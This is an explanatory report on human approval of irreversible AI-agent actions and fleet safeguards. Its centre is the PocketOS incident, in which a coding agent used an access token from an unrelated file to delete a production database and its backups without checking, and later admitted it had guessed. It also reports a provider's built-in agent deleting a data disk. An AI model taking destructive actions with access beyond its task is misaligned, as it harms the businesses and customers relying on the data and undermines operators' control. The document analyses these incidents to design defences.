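Operators often have a person approve irreversible actions, which works only if the person has time to read the requests. When Chen and colleagues set Cordon to approve every request, the 45 tasks produced 45 requests, and the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 for the unprotected agent. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks were about a quarter shorter than with the unprotected agent, which implies a wait of 12 to 13 seconds per request. The experiment used fixed policies (approve, reject, or a mixture), so it measured the delay in the prototype but not how well people judge such requests.

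Suppose each of 300 instances makes one approval request per hour. A single employee who spent the entire hour on approvals would have 12 seconds for each request, enough for little more than a glance. If a proper check takes two minutes, the work requires ten employees full time.

The most useful step is to reduce the number of actions that need approval. If the shop delays every volume deletion by two days, an instance can request one without approval, because the shop can cancel it during the delay. A single approval can also cover a batch of actions, such as sending one email text to a list of 400 recipients, with a limit of one message each. Software can handle checks with a definite answer, such as whether the refund exceeds the price, and leave people the questions that require judgement.

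An approval can also become outdated before it is used. Suppose an employee approves a €30 refund at 10:00, and the chat instance arranges a replacement lamp at 10:05. If the billing instance pays the refund at 10:10, its approval is still valid, but the employee would no longer give it. Cordon ties each approval to one action, one destination and a time window, and it checks the transaction against the current intent, permissions and policy before committing it. The approval request should therefore list the facts it depends on, such as "no replacement booked", so that the harness can recheck them immediately before the payment and ask the employee again if any have changed.

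### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with the backups on the same volume. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and records that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging, the company's test environment.

The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent the deletion request directly to Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's software did not require confirmation, and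 the call took nine seconds.

When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but this one fits the sequence of events. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them, but this did not prevent the deletion.

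Reports disagree about whether PocketOS got its data back. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that PocketOS permanently lost everything since a three-month-old backup, and that Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full", and quotes a 27 April message from Crane confirming a recovery. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also states that the customer has all its data again.

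These reports seem to describe different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and Jacobs's account matches that stage. Both companies confirmed the recovery, but the evidence that it was complete is mainly Railway's statement, because Crane did not mention in the message how much had been recovered.

For about three days, PocketOS could not reverse the deletion, although Railway could. The deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, and Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so PocketOS had no reason to count on another copy. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up backups, though he doesn't say which copy it used. The rental businesses had also spent days working by hand, and restoring the data could not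 recover that time.

### Similar deletions

At the time, Railway held deletions made in its dashboard for 48 hours, during which they could be undone, but carried out deletions requested by software immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software requests after the incident. That delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion.

Later cases suggest caution about this promise. *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) describes a customer who accidentally deleted a live project from the command line on 18 June 2026 while removing empty ones. Railway's support replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Either the April change did not cover this kind of deletion or the reply was out of date. An operator could check by deleting an unimportant volume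 and trying to recover it.

In another case, *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (2026), a customer asked Railway to restore a project deleted in early May, and an employee answered that it could not be recovered because the 48-hour window had passed. The provider may also decline to help. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 requested an emergency restore, and Railway's support bot replied that the company does not recover data lost through a user's own actions. PocketOS got a different result after a public post reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

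Using the provider's own agent does not guarantee that data is safe either. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, replaced the database and deleted the disk with the data. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it conflicts with Abdelwahab's earlier description of the agent as staging all destructive operations for review.

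A provider's hidden backup may also depend on the provider's own supplier. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, which took Railway's service offline. A customer that needed Railway to restore a volume that day would presumably have had to wait for Google to unblock the account.

### What a fleet would add

The PocketOS deletion involved one agent and one token. If 100 instances met the same credential mismatch, and each had an independent 1% chance of deleting something, the chance of at least one deletion would be 63%. But instances of one model aren't independent, so a situation that leads one to delete a volume may lead many to do the same within minutes, perhaps with the same token from the same file.

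Other instances would also keep working after the deletion. Suppose a car rental company loses its bookings table, and the harness replaces it with an empty one so that the software keeps running. A support instance emails a customer with a valid booking to say she has none. A sales instance finds every car free and rents hers to somebody else. When the provider restores the original table two days later, the company has two customers for one car and can't recall the email. It also has to merge two days of new bookings into the old table.

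The harness could limit this damage by pausing all writes and outgoing messages as soon as a production table disappears or shrinks sharply. Instances would lose some working time to false alarms, but few would act on an empty database.

A 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent helps less in a fleet, because somebody has to notice the mistake in time. If the instances delete 200 temporary volumes a day, about 400 deletions are pending at any moment, and a mistaken one looks like the rest. Software can check each pending deletion against the list of volumes that live services use and alert an employee to any match. An instance told to free up storage might also permanently delete the pending volumes, so only a separate account should have permission to do that.

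The operator can also cap total deletions across the fleet, for example at one production volume a day. At least one backup should be stored with another company, under credentials that no instance can read.
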